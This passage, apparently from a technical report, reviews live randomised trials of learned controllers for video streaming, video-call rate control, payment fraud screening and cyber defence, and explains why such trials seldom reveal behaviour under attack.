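Unlike a simulator score, a live trial can show how often the simulated conditions occur in real use, because real people and networks supply the conditions. In the most reliable kind, which companies call an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns each session, call or payment to one of several systems, so only the systems and chance can explain a difference in results.

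### Learned video streaming at Stanford and Facebook

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of five programs for choosing video quality. The trial ran for about eight months in 2019 on Puffer, a free website on which Stanford researchers stream live television. The site assigned each viewing session to a program at random, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

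BBA is a simple rule based on how much video is in the buffer. MPC and RobustMPC predict the download speed from recent speeds and plan several chunks ahead. Fugu plans the same way, but uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk would take to arrive. The network learns from past Puffer downloads by supervised learning. Only Pensieve, the streaming controller described earlier, learned its decisions by reinforcement learning.

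| Program | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM) | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Pensieve delivered a worse picture than BBA as measured by SSIM, which is how closely the compressed picture matches the original. It did not clearly reduce stalls, since the difference was about 0.7 seconds per hour of video and each program's stall figure has a 95% margin of error of 13% to 21%. Fugu beat BBA on all three measures.

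The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve, which aims for a high bitrate, while the other four programs received the SSIM of every available chunk. Unrepresentative training data explains only part of Pensieve's result. When Yan and colleagues retrained it on download speeds recorded at Puffer and tested it for another month, it improved but still did significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

In an emulator like the one in Pensieve's original tests, Pensieve stalled less than any other program. But the emulator replays recorded speeds, which leaves out much of what happens on a real connection, such as changing delays, competing traffic and the effect of a chunk's size on its download speed. A copy of Fugu that Yan and colleagues trained in the emulator did far worse on Puffer than every other program, although the same design did well when trained on real downloads.

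Fugu also provides some live evidence on drift. Its model was retrained every day, but versions trained up to 11 months earlier performed just as well. Yan and colleagues suggest that Puffer's audience may have changed little, and warn that Fugu could still fail on an unfamiliar network.

Facebook tested a learned controller against its hand-written rule on a much larger scale, in a one-week A/B test covering more than 30 million viewing sessions (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*). Average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%, though Yan and colleagues point out that the change in stalls was within statistical noise. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%.

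Viewers did not receive the neural network itself. To make the policy easier to check, the engineers replaced it with a formula that approximated its choices:

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × video in the buffer + c

The player then picked the highest available bitrate below the target. In simulation, the formula's average stall rate was 0.8% higher than the network's. The trial therefore shows that reinforcement learning can help engineers find a good simple rule, but it provides little evidence of how a neural network behaves in live use.

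Mao and colleagues believe the gains were modest mainly because most viewers were on well-connected desktops and laptops. The learned policy also used the same measurements as the old rule. They consider reinforcement learning less practical for a policy this simple than Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a few settings by testing promising combinations.

### Later streaming trials

Gelato, a newer controller trained by reinforcement learning, did much better on Puffer. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* that it was the first program on the site to achieve statistically significant improvements in both picture quality and stalling. It stalled 75% less than CausalSim, a tuned version of an older rule, and 78% less than Fugu.

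Like Pensieve, Gelato was trained in a simulator, but with a different mix of examples. Most recorded streams are easy, and fewer than 6.5% had an average speed below the bitrate of the best-quality video, so training on random recordings includes few slow connections. Gelato's training system groups similar recordings and uses the rare, difficult groups more often.

According to *Plume* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the trial ran from October 2022 to October 2023 and covered 58.9 years of video across the programs compared. Gelato kept its lead even though its training recordings, from April and May 2021, were 16 to 30 months old during the trial. The version of Fugu in the trial was probably trained in February 2019, and its age may explain part of Gelato's lead.

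Commercial services may have less room for improvement. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where more than 90% of users have no stalls on a typical day. In a five-day A/B test, the company compared its existing algorithm with two versions, one favouring picture quality and the other fewer stalls. Bitrate differed by about 0.5% and stalling by up to 2%, but watch time did not differ significantly.

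Kuaishou then tested a system that uses Bayesian optimisation, instead of reinforcement learning, to adjust the algorithm to each viewer's tolerance for stalls. On 8% of the platform's traffic, it cut stalling by 1.3% overall and by about 15% for users with connections slower than 2 Mbps. As at Facebook, the benefit was greatest on slow connections.

### Learned rate control for video calls

A video call cannot build up a long buffer, so a sending rate that is too high soon causes freezes. This makes trial-and-error learning on real calls unattractive. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory test of such training. Compared with GCC, Google's widely used hand-written controller, 62% of the calls made during training had a lower bitrate and 43% froze more.

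Mowgli instead learns from logs of GCC's past calls, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning. GCC usually changes its rate in the right direction but too late. In one example, it took 40 seconds to make use of extra bandwidth. Mowgli learns from the logs to make the same changes sooner. It lowers its estimate of a decision's value when the logs contain nothing similar, which discourages untested behaviour.

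In emulation, Mowgli raised bitrates by 15–39% and cut freezes by 60–100% compared with GCC. Agarwal and colleagues then made test calls, without real callers, over mobile networks in four US cities, alternating between the two controllers while walking or riding in trains, buses and cars. In the two cities that had supplied the training logs, Mowgli's bitrate ranged from 3% higher than GCC's to about double, depending on the percentile compared. In the two new cities, it was 2–21% higher. The calls showed no measurable difference in freezes, but freezes are rare, and each controller made only 120 calls in each pair of cities.

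Microsoft has tested a similar approach on its customers' calls. In *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025) trained a program on about a million recorded Teams calls to estimate the available bandwidth, which determines the sending rate. The program's reward was the sound and picture quality predicted by models of human ratings.

Microsoft first ran the program in shadow mode, where its decisions had no effect, and then gradually gave it control of more calls. The final A/B test lasted two weeks and randomly assigned more than 25 million calls to either the new program or the existing rule-based one. Among calls that users rated, 1.60% were rated poor with the new program and 1.80% with the rule-based one, a difference of about one call in 500. Microsoft reports this as an 11.41% relative reduction, but the p-value of 0.022 implies a 95% confidence interval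 of roughly 2% to 21%. The new program now runs in Teams.

Predicted video quality rose by an average of only 0.002 points on a five-point scale, and sound quality barely changed. The same learning method had raised predicted quality by an average of 0.085 points on 30 emulated connections, more than 40 times as much.

The choice of test connections probably explains much of this difference. The old program averaged 2.5 points on the emulated connections but more than 4 on real calls. On the four fastest emulated connections, which had steady speeds of 3 to 8 Mbps, the two programs' scores differed by less than 0.01 points. If most real calls resemble those four, even a perfectly accurate emulator would predict only a small average gain.

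Assigning calls at random also misses harm to other people on the same link. If the new program sends faster by taking their bandwidth, the trial records only the caller's gain.

### What a payment trial could measure

Replaying past payments through a new system cannot show whether it would be right to approve those that the old system declined, because the declined payments have no labels showing whether they were fraudulent. A live trial with random assignment allows a fair comparison of the two systems without those labels.

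Suppose a bank splits 200,000 payments of $100 evenly between two systems:

| System | Genuine payments approved | Frauds approved | Income at 2%, minus fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98,500 | 60 | $191,000 |
| B | 98,000 | 40 | $192,000 |

The two groups should contain almost the same number of genuine customers, so B must have wrongly declined about 500 more of them, although the bank cannot identify which ones. B is still better overall because it stopped 20 more frauds. But that difference is only about two standard errors, so the bank would need a larger trial to be confident. It would also have to wait weeks after the last payment for disputes to arrive.

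Fraudsters can distort the comparison by trying again. A thief declined by one system may succeed with the next card under the other, which shifts fraud into the other group and makes the stricter system's group look safer. Tax and colleagues describe another link between the groups. When investigators find a fraud in one group, they may write a rule to catch similar cases, and if the rule applies to all payments, it also protects the other group.

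None of the fraud results described earlier came from a randomised live trial. Vimal and Wadhwa at Mastercard used public datasets, and the bandit that chose payments to investigate was tested on recorded card data. eBay's own figures come from a live system, but they follow one model over time, with no comparison group. They also show that a short trial can mislead, because a test of that model ending in April 2026 would have missed the sharp fall in precision the following month.

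### Learned cyber defence is still at the research stage

Security teams already automate responses to intrusions with playbooks, scripts that isolate or reinstall a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. But Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no automated defender in production that used reinforcement learning to learn its response policy.

Nobody can train a reinforcement learning agent against live intrusions on a working network, so almost all the evidence comes from simulators and small emulated testbeds, such as the 32-machine network that Han and colleagues used. An emulated network can reproduce more of the behaviour of real equipment than a simulator such as CAGE, but researchers still choose the attacks.

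Shadow mode could show how many healthy machines a learned defender would have restored on an ordinary day, and so how much disruption it would cause. But it could not show whether the defender would have stopped a real intruder, because the intruder would have reacted to the defender's actions. An A/B test would be difficult, because a single organisation is unlikely to have enough serious intrusions to compare two defenders reliably.

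### Why live trials seldom reveal behaviour under attack

The streaming and call trials measured ordinary use, with no opponent assigned to disrupt the controllers. An attack on a few calls would not have shown up in the averages. If an attack removed 60% of the quality of one call in 10,000, average quality would fall by only 0.006%, far less than the 0.05% improvement in video quality that Microsoft measured.

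Searches in emulators, such as the one by Hè and colleagues, can find conditions that cause large losses, and a live trial can help estimate how often those conditions arise by chance. Even if they are rare, that is little reassurance against an attacker, who can create them on purpose and repeatedly.

Opponents also need time to adapt. When a bank introduces a new screening system, fraudsters are still using methods that worked against the old one, so the new system may look better in its first few weeks than it will later. The bank could keep a small random group of payments on the old system for several months and watch whether the new system's lead shrinks. It would also have to check total fraud losses, since the old system may start to look better only because fraudsters have switched to methods designed to beat the new one.
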